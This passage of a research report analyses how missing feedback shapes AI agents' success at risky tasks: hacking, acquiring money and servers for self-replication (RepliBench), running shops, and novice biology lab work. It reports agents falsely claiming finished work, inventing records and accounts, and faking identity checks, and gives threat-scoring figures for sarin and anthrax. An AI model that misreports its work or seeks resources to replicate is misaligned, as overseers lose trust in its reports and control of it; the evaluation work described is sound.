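Park and Choi also measured how much a success signal improved the final website, which started with an average of 33 sign-ups. It ended with 77 when the agent's claims determined which changes were kept, 87 with the stronger judge and 113 with the simulated visitors. When the agent was told only whether its change was an improvement, with no numbers, the website reached 110. Most of the benefit apparently came from undoing harmful changes. An intruder often could not undo a mistake, so the same yes-or-no answer might be less useful in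 an attack.

### Ambiguous replies in security tasks

A small experiment in *Beyond End-to-End Success* gives some evidence on the other side. Agents explored a simulated network in which the most obvious route to the goal returned an unclear reply. A second try worked in the "transient" version, while in the "persistent" version the reply stayed unclear no matter how often the agent tried. A third version returned an explicit failure instead, but the published comparison covers only the two ambiguous ones.

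Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 8 of 10 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 10. Both of Flash's failures came before it received the unclear reply, so the models succeeded in all 18 runs in which they received it. In a related task, the obvious route was blocked by a clear failure in some runs, by an unclear failure in others, and not at all in the rest. The two models completed all 30 of these runs.

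The researchers wanted to see whether agents would check the reply, keep trying or give up on the route. They could not compare these responses because the agents generally switched to another route after the first unclear reply, and no agent received a second one in any of the 20 runs. In the transient version, agents that switched abandoned a route that was about to work, but they could still continue because another was available.

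These results show that agents do not always mistake an unclear reply for success, and that they may not need to interpret the reply if they can take another route. They don't show how well agents recognize an ambiguous success, because the agents never had to decide whether the first route had worked. Eighteen successes out of 18 are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 85%. A network with only one way in, or one that locked out intruders after a few attempts, would be a harder test.

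Results like these may not apply to later models. In another of the study's tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash found a piece of information it needed later in 95% of runs when given a hint about which services used which protocol, compared with 66% when given an irrelevant message. The same hint reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate from 99% to 79%. After finding the information, the newer model finished the task in only 36% of runs, compared with 98% for the older model. An evaluator who knew only that the older model had trouble finding the information would have looked for the newer model's problem in the wrong part of the task.

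### When passing the tests is not enough

Kaddour and colleagues counted a patch as successful if it passed the tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has compared such tests with human judgement. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects and passed the hidden tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then examined 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and found that none was ready for use.

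Most of the problems with the four passing patches were in things the tests did not cover. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing a passing patch would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do the whole task. One of the four also failed to do its main job correctly, even though it passed the tests.

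In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches written by AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to adjust for the reviewers' strictness. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still 24 percentage points below their pass rates on the tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

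The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after getting comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models cannot produce acceptable patches. It also tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from 2025.

For a dangerous task, the size of the gap depends on what the user wants. A criminal doesn't care whether an attack program has good documentation or follows a project's style rules, so METR's 24-point gap would greatly exaggerate how often a passing test misleads an attacker. The patch that passed its tests but did not do its job is a closer comparison, because an attack program might work on the attacker's local copy but fail on a target with different settings.

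METR's results also affect how to read Kaddour and colleagues' figures. The figures understate the reviewers' overconfidence if some patches that passed the tests did not really work, and overstate it if the tests rejected some good patches. Neither experiment measures these errors for SWE-bench Pro.

### False reports from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Kaddour and colleagues' experiment with models from mid-2026 or later. The closest evidence comes from studies of what agents report after they finish.

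In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. All the files fitted into each model's working memory, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what it had covered. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread.

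In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27% it did not mention the gap. The combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6, and more capable models were not reliably more honest. Agents that made false claims missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

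Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents failed to consult or report evidence they had, which is different from mistaken belief. The record of each run showed which files the agent had opened. An operator who read only the final report would be misled in either case. A simple program that compared the list of files with the record would catch every unopened file, but no such program can tell whether stolen data is valuable. The researchers had also refined their tasks until agents often failed to cover everything, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

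Another 2026 study, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the state of simulated phone and computer apps. Agents that gave an explicit signal when they finished claimed success in 76% of their failed runs. That is a false acceptance rate if the claims reflected what the agents believed. Rates were higher on easier tasks because agents declared success after looking at very little. Judges that read the records tended to believe a confident closing message, so they are a weak substitute for checking the apps themselves.

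Agents can also treat a partial check as proof that the whole task succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code to the wrong place and reported "Done". The study found 56 claims in which an agent inferred a final result from an intermediate step or a limited check.

An agent may also recognize a problem but fail to act on it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks but responded correctly in only 26. A correct response meant stopping, giving the right reason and not inventing a result, so the other 28 include several kinds of mistake. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 similarly kept attacking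 after acknowledging that a system might be real.

Better agent software might reduce such mistakes. An automated search for better prompts and control programs raised the share of correct responses from 45% to 94% on the tasks used for the search. But in a similar search on customer-service tasks, the improvement disappeared on new tasks, and the agent completed 28% of the feasible ones, down from 59%. An attacker who tuned an agent to notice failure could therefore end up with one that gives up too easily.

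### From code to dangerous tasks

The false acceptance rate of 72% is probably too high an estimate for steps that an intruder can test, because Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read, whereas a hacking agent can try out what it has found. The agents in the ambiguous-reply experiment could also act. Kaddour and colleagues caution that overconfidence may differ outside programming.

The error rate could be higher when agents judge whether stolen data is genuine, because a decoy, unlike a faulty patch, is designed to deceive its reviewer. A document's value may also depend on facts missing from the agent's records, much as Park and Choi's judge could not see how visitors would react. A second review would not supply those facts.

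How much a false acceptance sets an agent back depends on whether a later step exposes the mistake. A bad password, like those Claude reported in the GTG-1002 campaign, usually fails at the next login, so the agent loses only some time. If the agent steals the wrong database, no later step reveals the mistake.

An agent that doubts a real success can also ruin an attack, but this seems to be less common. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers seldom gave working patches very low estimates, and the agent in Park and Choi's experiment never doubted its own changes. If hacking agents behave similarly, missing feedback will seldom stop them after a step that worked. More often, it will let them continue after a failed step or finish with the wrong result.

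## Attempts to acquire money, computing power and accounts

An agent that tries to open an account, sell something or rent a server usually gets a reply, but the reply may not be final, so the agent can read it correctly and still end up with nothing. A bank can leave an application pending for days. A cloud provider can approve an account and freeze it a week later because a payment looks suspicious. A customer can pay and then get the money back by disputing the charge.

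Judgements about success should state when they were made. If an agent concludes on Monday that it has a working account, that conclusion can be correct at the time even if the provider closes the account on Thursday. Whether obtaining the account counts as a success depends on what the agent needed it for. If an account had a 5% chance of being frozen each day, it would have a 95% chance of lasting one day but only a 21% chance of lasting 30.

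Some results are much clearer than others. A program can check in seconds whether a rented server responds to a login. A bitcoin transfer appears in a public ledger and is very hard to reverse once the network has confirmed it. But a pending bank application looks the same to the applicant whether the bank is about to approve or refuse it.

### Skills for autonomous replication

AISI built a benchmark in 2025 to test whether AI systems have the skills to copy themselves across the internet without human help. AISI's *RepliBench* covers four capabilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on other computers, obtaining the money or computing power to run them, and keeping access to those computers. AISI arrived at these with a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from an outcome to everything it requires.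 The result was 20 families of tasks. (AISI's post gives the number of individual tasks as both 65 and 86.)

In one task family for obtaining resources, the agent must sign up for an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it must use fabricated pictures to pass a simple version of a Know Your Customer check, which banks use to verify the identity of new customers. Other tasks involve persuading simulated people to hand over money, renting a suitable machine from a computing provider, and sending a bitcoin transaction. AISI ran all the tests in an isolated environment and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

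AISI scored the models by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best of the seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, or on nine when only the hardest version of each counted. Pass@10 is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds on 6.7% of independent attempts scores 50%. A real provider might also notice that the attempts are related and block the tenth application because of the first nine.

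AISI does not say whether the agents saw their scores. Some agents claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing, while others submitted incomplete solutions or stopped early despite instructions not to. AISI describes the false claims of completion as a form of task avoidance, so they may not show what the agents believed, and it would be wrong to count them as false acceptances.

The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, although AISI expected later models to do much better as image generation improved.

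In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave newer results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 task families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at installing copies and keeping access. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions. It seems to have published no RepliBench results for 2026 models, which would probably score higher.

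### What the simulated services leave out

RepliBench includes some of the checks that companies run on new customers, but AISI doesn't describe a waiting period or a later review that could close an approved account. Real companies also look for patterns across many customers, and their staff can ask awkward questions. A real person who hands over money may become suspicious the next day and call the bank.

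These omissions can make a chained estimate too high. Suppose an agent in a simulation opens an account 80% of the time, then makes a payment 90% of the time, then gets a server running 95% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 68%. If a real provider froze 40% of such accounts within a week, only 41% of attempts would still have a server at the end of the week. The milestone method would still give 68%, even if all three success rates were correct, because it doesn't account for completed stages being undone.

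AISI says that a model that can't perform every component task probably can't replicate itself, but that success on all of them would not prove that it could. A simulation without delays or fraud departments should be easier than the real task, so failure in it looks like good evidence of inability.

That argument has two problems. First, the task an agent fails may not be necessary. AISI says that models that fail the identity check would have trouble using the traditional financial system "without human enablers", but a person might help them. Second, an agent can fail a simulation for reasons that wouldn't apply outside it. Some models noticed that the RepliBench environment was simulated and then refused to finish the task.

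Evaluators could restore some of the missing feedback with little effort, though human suspicion would be harder to reproduce. A simulated provider could keep applications pending for several simulated days, approve some of them, and later freeze a random share of the accounts. The test could then measure how often the agent notices a freeze and whether it recovers.

### A shop in an office

Trials in which agents run small businesses show more of what happens after a transaction. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a messaging system, and it was meant to make a profit.

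The agent had real customers but no real suppliers. Its email tool could not send real messages, and Andon Labs, which ran the trial with Anthropic, played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Suppliers were therefore unlikely to cheat the agent or refuse its business.

The shop lost money. For a time, the agent told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't explain how anyone discovered this, but the agent would have had trouble noticing by itself, because a payment sent to the wrong account looks much like one that hasn't been made yet.

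A completed sale could also be misleading. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, metal cubes became popular, and the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. Each sale brought in money, and the loss was visible only to someone who compared the price with the cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying cubes that the agent then sold at a loss.

Clear feedback did not always help either. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up almost all the customers. The agent called this an excellent point and announced it would eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so the agent had to rely on notes.

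The agent's notes could contain false evidence. During an episode when it claimed to be a person, it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. It had also described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. An agent that invents a confirmation from a supplier may later treat it as real evidence of success, and checking its own notes won't reveal the mistake.

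### Credit, refunds and silence

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses, with total sales of more than $14,000. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents running the machines made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders, which could happen because the correct information no longer fitted in the agent's working memory or because the agent failed to look it up. The agents usually corrected themselves when challenged.

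An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these credits, worth $50,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. The shop apparently received nothing, but the agent later reported the purchase as a "major cash injection". It reported the danger only after somebody asked whether the sale was financially viable. It then calculated that the orders would cost about $493,000, against $40 in revenue, asked Andon Labs for advice, and eventually cancelled the orders.

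The agent already had the figures it needed, so it did not strictly need better feedback from outside. A program that compared each order with the bank balance and the cost of the goods would have stopped the sale. Many of the customers worked at AI companies and tried to trick the agents every day, which probably made such mistakes more common than in an ordinary shop. But a criminal's agent would also deal with people who wanted to cheat it.

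Another agent made the opposite mistake and treated a delay as a permanent failure. Andon Labs staff processed refunds by hand, and at one point they did not respond for a while. After about 30 minutes, the agent managing the business concluded that payments were permanently blocked and the business was destroyed, although the refunds were only pending. It then created many useless notes and tasks. An agent that treated a bank's silence the same way might give up on an application that was about to succeed, or send so many more applications that the bank became suspicious.

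### Checks that improved the shop

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, weeks with losses largely disappeared. The agent could now collect payment before placing an order, set reminders for itself, and always see what it had paid for its stock. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

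Several of these changes give the agent feedback sooner. Seeing the purchase cost lets it spot a loss before the sale instead of in the accounts afterwards, and a reminder prompts it to return to a pending order. But Anthropic changed many things at once, and its employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the results don't show how much each change helped.

Adding a second agent as the shop's chief executive seems to have helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

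People still caught some serious mistakes. The two agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States. A willing customer and a good price would have made the deal look like a success. The agent also could not pay for anything by itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

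When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar shop, the trial ended after three weeks, according to Futurism. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring. He has a stake in the result, but his account fits the improvement Anthropic reported.

### Real suppliers and a real permit office

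In 2026, Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of businesses that deal with the public. One agent, running on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April. *The barista is human* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that by May the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

The café's agent dealt with outside suppliers and public authorities. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent applied to the police for permission to put seats outside. The agent submitted the application through an online form, including a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. Andon Labs says the agent eventually applied successfully, but an evaluator who stopped the test at submission would have recorded a success too early.

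The agent also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. A supplier's confirmation shows that an order went through but not whether it made sense. The agent recognized some of its mistakes and often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. It was too late to fix others, and the café's staff put the strangest deliveries on a shelf for customers to see.

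Profit takes even longer to show whether an agent has succeeded. Andon Labs gave another agent, running on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card to open a shop in San Francisco that rents for $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described the shop as "losing money fast". New shops often lose money at first, so neither the agent nor its owners could conclude from a few bad months that the business had failed.

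Willison objects to these experiments because they waste the time of suppliers and officials who never agreed to take part. A more realistic test of criminal acquisition would be worse, because the agent would have to deceive real banks or customers. That may be why none of these trials seems to describe a bank reversing an agent's payment or a provider freezing its account, and why nobody knows how much these measures would reduce success.

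The businesses also depended on people for things that an agent acting alone would have to obtain itself. Andon Labs signed the San Francisco lease and supplied the credit card, much as an evaluator sets up the starting point when testing a single stage of a task. RepliBench tests whether an agent can open an account, and the shops show what agents do over weeks with accounts that people gave them. An agent acting alone would have to open an account and keep it, and if the account were frozen, it might have to pass the identity check again.

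## Laboratory work with delayed results

In a biology laboratory, a person can finish a step and be unable to tell that day whether it worked, whereas an agent can discover that an account is frozen by trying to use it.

### Why a step is hard to judge

Waiting is part of the problem, because cells take days to grow and a tube of clear liquid often looks the same whether or not the step that produced it worked. If each result takes two weeks, an eight-week project has time for four attempts in a row. An agent in CyberGym, by contrast, could read an exit code and try again at once. Researchers can save time by running several versions in parallel, but they must choose the versions before learning from any of them.

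A result may also mean little without a control, a comparison test that shows how to interpret the main one. If a test for some product comes back negative, either the product is missing or the test failed. If the test also comes back negative on a sample known to contain the product, the test is at fault. Positive results need controls too, because the same thing might have happened anyway. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) studies small moving constructs made of frog cells, which receive an electrical pulse. Its first task is to separate behaviours that depend on the pulse from those that occur equally often whatever the researchers do.

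A failure at the end may not show which step caused it. A procedure with four steps that each work 80% of the time fails 59% of the time. If the researcher can measure only the final product, then after a failure the chance that the first step was the first to go wrong is 34%, and the chances for the other three are 27%, 22% and 17%. Even the best guess is wrong about two times in three, so the researcher may have to start again from the beginning.

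The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had this difficulty with its biological weapons programme in the 1990s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which draws on interviews with leading members conducted for Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), describes how the group released large amounts of material several times and apparently harmed nobody. Members who accidentally exposed themselves also stayed healthy. The cult's leader eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into a useless pursuit. Bleek thinks the group most likely never had a dangerous organism, but its later steps would probably have failed as well, and the causes remain somewhat unclear even to analysts. Missing feedback was only part of the problem, since an early test on mice had shown no effect and the group went ahead anyway.

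### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks resembled parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants received goals without instructions and could try each task as often as they liked.

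The trial mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people who had AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who didn't (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance. The trial also doesn't rule out a large effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

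The table gives the results for each task, along with those for its milestone where Hong and colleagues report them.

| Task | Milestone, with models | Milestone, internet only | Success, with models | Success, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | – | – | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 75% | 64% | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 29% | 24% | 16% | 18% |
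| Producing a harmless virus | 13% | 13% | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 18% | 9% | 10% | 7% |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and people with models finished that task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at it, compared with 63% of those without. That difference would be significant on its own, but the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes.

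Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into smaller steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 monitored steps. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the steps within a task are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so a few capable people in one group can raise its completion rates at every step of the task.

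To get a more sensitive estimate, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it, although the model put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, which is another reason to treat 1.42 as a rough figure.

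The models tested are also old by now. GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks of the trial left. According to a co-author's account for METR (2026), four new frontier models came out during the trial. In Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, but nobody seems to have published a repeat.

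### What the participants knew

Staff confirmed most results by measuring samples participants submitted. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so the people measuring them did not know who had used AI. For the DNA task, participants could send samples for sequencing and get results within 24 hours. They then compared the sequences with the target themselves, and staff checked the comparison.

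Participants therefore got some clear signs that they had succeeded. Anyone allowed to start producing virus also knew that their cells had passed, because that was a condition for starting. Hong and colleagues do not say whether staff reported every other result. Staff probably did report results for the liquid-measuring task. Participants typically needed five attempts with AI and eight without, and they would have had little reason to keep trying if they thought they had passed.

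The trial did not measure a recognition rate or a false acceptance rate for any step, because the researchers did not ask participants, before staff measured a sample, whether they thought it would pass. A repeat of the trial could add that question with almost no extra work.

The closest evidence concerns bad advice from AI models, which often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI made their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong or incomplete answer. Some participants evidently acted on bad advice, but that is a different mistake from misreading an experiment. Even bad advice is hard to count, because someone has to find it in hundreds of pages of conversations, which METR lists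 as an open problem.

The small number of successes is a simpler explanation than missing feedback for why the trial found no clear difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Missing feedback is a poor explanation because both groups had their samples assessed in the same way, so any lack of feedback would probably have held both back. The DNA task also had a low success rate, even though its participants could get a sequence back within a day.

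Feedback might matter more outside the trial, where a beginner would have to arrange the measurements as well as the work. The trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a sequencing service, and did not test what would happen without them.

### Multiplying the task results

The trial also shows how a chained estimate can go wrong. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. But the rates in the table cover everyone, not only the people who had completed the earlier tasks. Multiplying them gives 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without, or two or three people in total, but nine people completed all three tasks.

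Double counting explains part of the gap. Only people who had succeeded with cells could try to produce virus, so the success rate for virus production already includes the difficulty of growing cells. Counting that difficulty only once raises the estimates to 2.8% and 2.2%, or about four people.

The rest is probably due to the same people doing well at several tasks. In the internet-only group, five of the nine people who produced virus had also assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the whole group. The twenty-five people who left early or missed too many sessions add to this pattern, since only four of them succeeded even with the cells. The product is therefore too low, for the same reason as in the earlier example of software that an agent knows well.

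One of the milestones also turned out to be unnecessary. In the group with AI, 14 people succeeded at producing virus but only ten reached the milestone for that task, so at least four succeeded without it. A chained estimate that required the milestone could not have exceeded 13%, while the true rate was 18%. People could probably skip the milestone because the researchers had reduced the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, to allow for the limited supplies they had given participants. They did this after the trial but before learning who had used AI. When the threshold for success is lowered like this, a milestone that everyone needed to reach under the original threshold may no longer be necessary.

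However, 5.2% and 6.6% are not end-to-end success rates, because participants received ready-made DNA for the virus task instead of using what they had assembled. An unnoticed mistake in one task therefore could not ruin the next. Participants also did not have to obtain equipment or set up a laboratory. These additional demands would lower the success rate of a real project, but such a project could also last longer than eight weeks.

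Before the trial, the researchers overestimated how often people without AI would succeed at two of the three core tasks. They assumed success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42%. Multiplying these gives a 13% chance of completing all three, and allowing for a link between growing cells and producing virus raised the estimate to 18.8%. The cell figure was about right, but the actual rates for DNA and virus were 18% and 12%. The outside virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey did no better. They typically expected 30% of the internet-only group to complete all three tasks, more than four times the actual share. Predicting how often beginners will succeed at a laboratory task seems to be very hard, even for people who know the work well.

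### A threat score from written steps

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, estimate the danger of a model without laboratory work. They ask the model for instructions for making a weapon, divide the answer into steps, and multiply the estimated chances of success at each step to get an overall chance of success. They then multiply this by the average number of casualties in past attacks with that weapon. For sarin, a nerve agent, the estimated chance of success was 0.82% and the past average was 2,315 casualties, giving a score of about 19 expected casualties per attempt.

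To estimate the chance that a step succeeds, a program converts the step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the 20 most similar texts in a collection with known outcomes, and takes the share that succeeded. If 17 of the 20 succeeded, the step gets 85%. Kim and Potluri describe the collection as a record of steps that people have carried out before, but the datasets they name are sets of exam questions, where success means answering correctly. The estimate may therefore be closer to the chance that a sentence is true than to the chance that a beginner can do what it describes.

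Two annotators with doctoral-level training also rated the instructions. For sarin, they estimated 0.5%, close to the program's figure. For anthrax, they estimated 16.5% and the program estimated 1.18%, a 14-fold difference. Kim and Potluri call their score an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the two anthrax figures differ by more than that. Nobody carried out the instructions, so we can't tell which estimate was more accurate.

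They also claim that the score is robust, with a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities causing an error of only about 1%. Their argument uses an approximation. If p is the average probability over n steps and αᵢ is the amount by which step i differs from that average, then

ln P(success) ≈ n ln p + (1/p) Σ αᵢ − (1/2p²) Σ αᵢ²

The middle term is zero because differences from an average always add up to zero. Only the last term remains, and it is small if the steps are similar, so in that case replacing the separate probabilities with their average does little harm. This reasoning doesn't cover cases where the average itself is wrong.

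A procedure with 20 steps and an average success rate of 80% per step has a 1.15% chance of success. If half the steps actually have a 72% success rate and half have 88%, the true chance is 1.04%, so using the average overstates it by about 10%. This error grows with the number of steps, so the claimed error of 1% is too low even here. But if every step has a 72% success rate, the true chance is 0.14%, and the estimate is eight times too high. The planners of the novice trial made this second kind of mistake, even with pilot work to guide them.

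MOCET has no term for recognizing whether a step has worked. Each step succeeds or fails, and the actor goes through the list once. Kim and Potluri assume that the actor can't check facts, ask the model follow-up questions or choose the best of several answers. If each step had an 80% chance of success, an actor who could recognize every failure and repeat that step once would raise that chance to 96%, and the chance of completing 20 steps from about 1% to 44%. The omission can therefore make the score too low, but it can also make it too high, since a real person might wrongly decide that a step had failed and throw away good work.

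Kim and Potluri acknowledge that they also assume correct information is enough to estimate the risk, but novices' results suggest that it isn't. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on computer-based biology tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, while the laboratory trial estimated a factor of 1.42 for success at a task. The gap suggests caution about estimating laboratory success from text alone, but it doesn't show how hard it is to turn knowledge into laboratory work, because the two figures measure different things.

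### Models that interpret laboratory results

An AI model that interprets experimental results well might make up for some of what a beginner lacks. OpenAI has tested whether a model can improve a standard method for joining pieces of DNA by proposing changes and learning from real experimental results. It chose this method partly because it has a single measurable goal, gives results within one or two days, and does not depend on living cells during the step under study. These conditions remove much of the delay and ambiguity that make other laboratory work hard to judge, so success here would be little evidence that a model could succeed in a project that takes weeks to produce one uncertain result.

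*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that an agent can follow a correct procedure, obtain a real measurement and still attach an unsupported explanation to it. The equipment won't reveal the mistake, because it measures only what its sensors can detect. This may not matter to somebody repeating a known procedure, since the product works whatever the agent believes about it. But the mistake matters a great deal after a failure, when the explanation determines what the agent changes next.

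A-Lab is an automated laboratory for making new materials. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a correction in January 2026 changed the claims about which of A-Lab's materials were new and how the attempts to make them had turned out. The review therefore cites A-Lab as proof that the parts of such a laboratory can work together, but does not treat its results as a reliable count of new materials.

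The experiment with frog cells includes a more direct test of an AI judge. The researchers show a language model an instruction and plots of a construct's behaviour, then compare its scores with independent measurements. The same design would work for ordinary laboratory steps. A model would judge each step from the evidence available at the time, and researchers would later measure what had happened and calculate the model's recognition and false acceptance rates. They would also need to include days when no result was visible yet, since a good judge would decline to answer on those days.

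## What missing feedback does to the estimate

An agent that has to judge whether its own steps worked will misjudge some of them, and a chained estimate has no term for these mistakes. The simple model below, which is new to this report, adds one. Nobody has tested the model, so its percentages show how the quantities are related but do not predict how often real attacks succeed.

### A model of one stage

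An agent gets up to n tries at a stage. Each try works with probability p. If it worked, the agent recognizes this with probability s, the recognition rate. If it failed, the agent accepts it as a success with probability f, the false acceptance rate. The agent stops at the first try it accepts and moves on. The whole task fails if that try had failed or if the agent accepts none of its tries. All tries are independent, and a success that the agent rejects is lost.

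The chance of completing the stage follows in three steps:

1. The agent accepts any one try with probability a = ps + (1 − p)f, because it can accept a real success or a failure.
2. It accepts one of its n tries with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.
3. Of the tries it accepts, a share ps/a really worked.

Multiplying the last two gives

P(stage) = (ps/a)(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

Suppose that each try has a 30% chance of working, the agent gets five tries per stage, and the task has four stages.

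| How the agent judges its tries | One stage | Four stages |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect signal (s = 1, f = 0) | 83.2% | 47.9% |
| Misses some successes (s = 0.9, f = 0) | 79.3% | 39.5% |
| Accepts some failures (s = 1, f = 0.2) | 64.4% | 17.2% |
| Makes both mistakes (s = 0.9, f = 0.2) | 61.1% | 14.0% |
| Accepts every first try (s = 1, f = 1) | 30.0% | 0.81% |

In the fourth row, a is 0.27 + 0.14, or 0.41. The agent accepts a result within five tries in 93% of runs, and 66% of the results it accepts are real successes, so it accepts a real success in 61.1% of runs. It accepts a failure in another 32% and runs out of tries in the remaining 7%.

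False acceptance causes most of the drop in the estimate, because a missed success wastes only one try, while an accepted failure makes the whole task fail. If the agent never accepted a failure, its chance of completing a stage would approach 100% as the number of tries grew, even if it often missed successes. If it recognized 90% of successes but accepted 20% of failures (s = 0.9, f = 0.2), unlimited tries would raise its chance of completing a stage to only 66%, and its chance of completing the whole task to only 19%.

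Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling in programming. They had AI models write at least 200 solutions to each of a set of short problems, accepted those that passed the standard tests, and then ran more thorough tests on them. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones. Some of these models could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that repeated tries solved nearly every problem when a perfect checker was available, but that the usual ways of picking out the right answer stopped improving before 100 tries.

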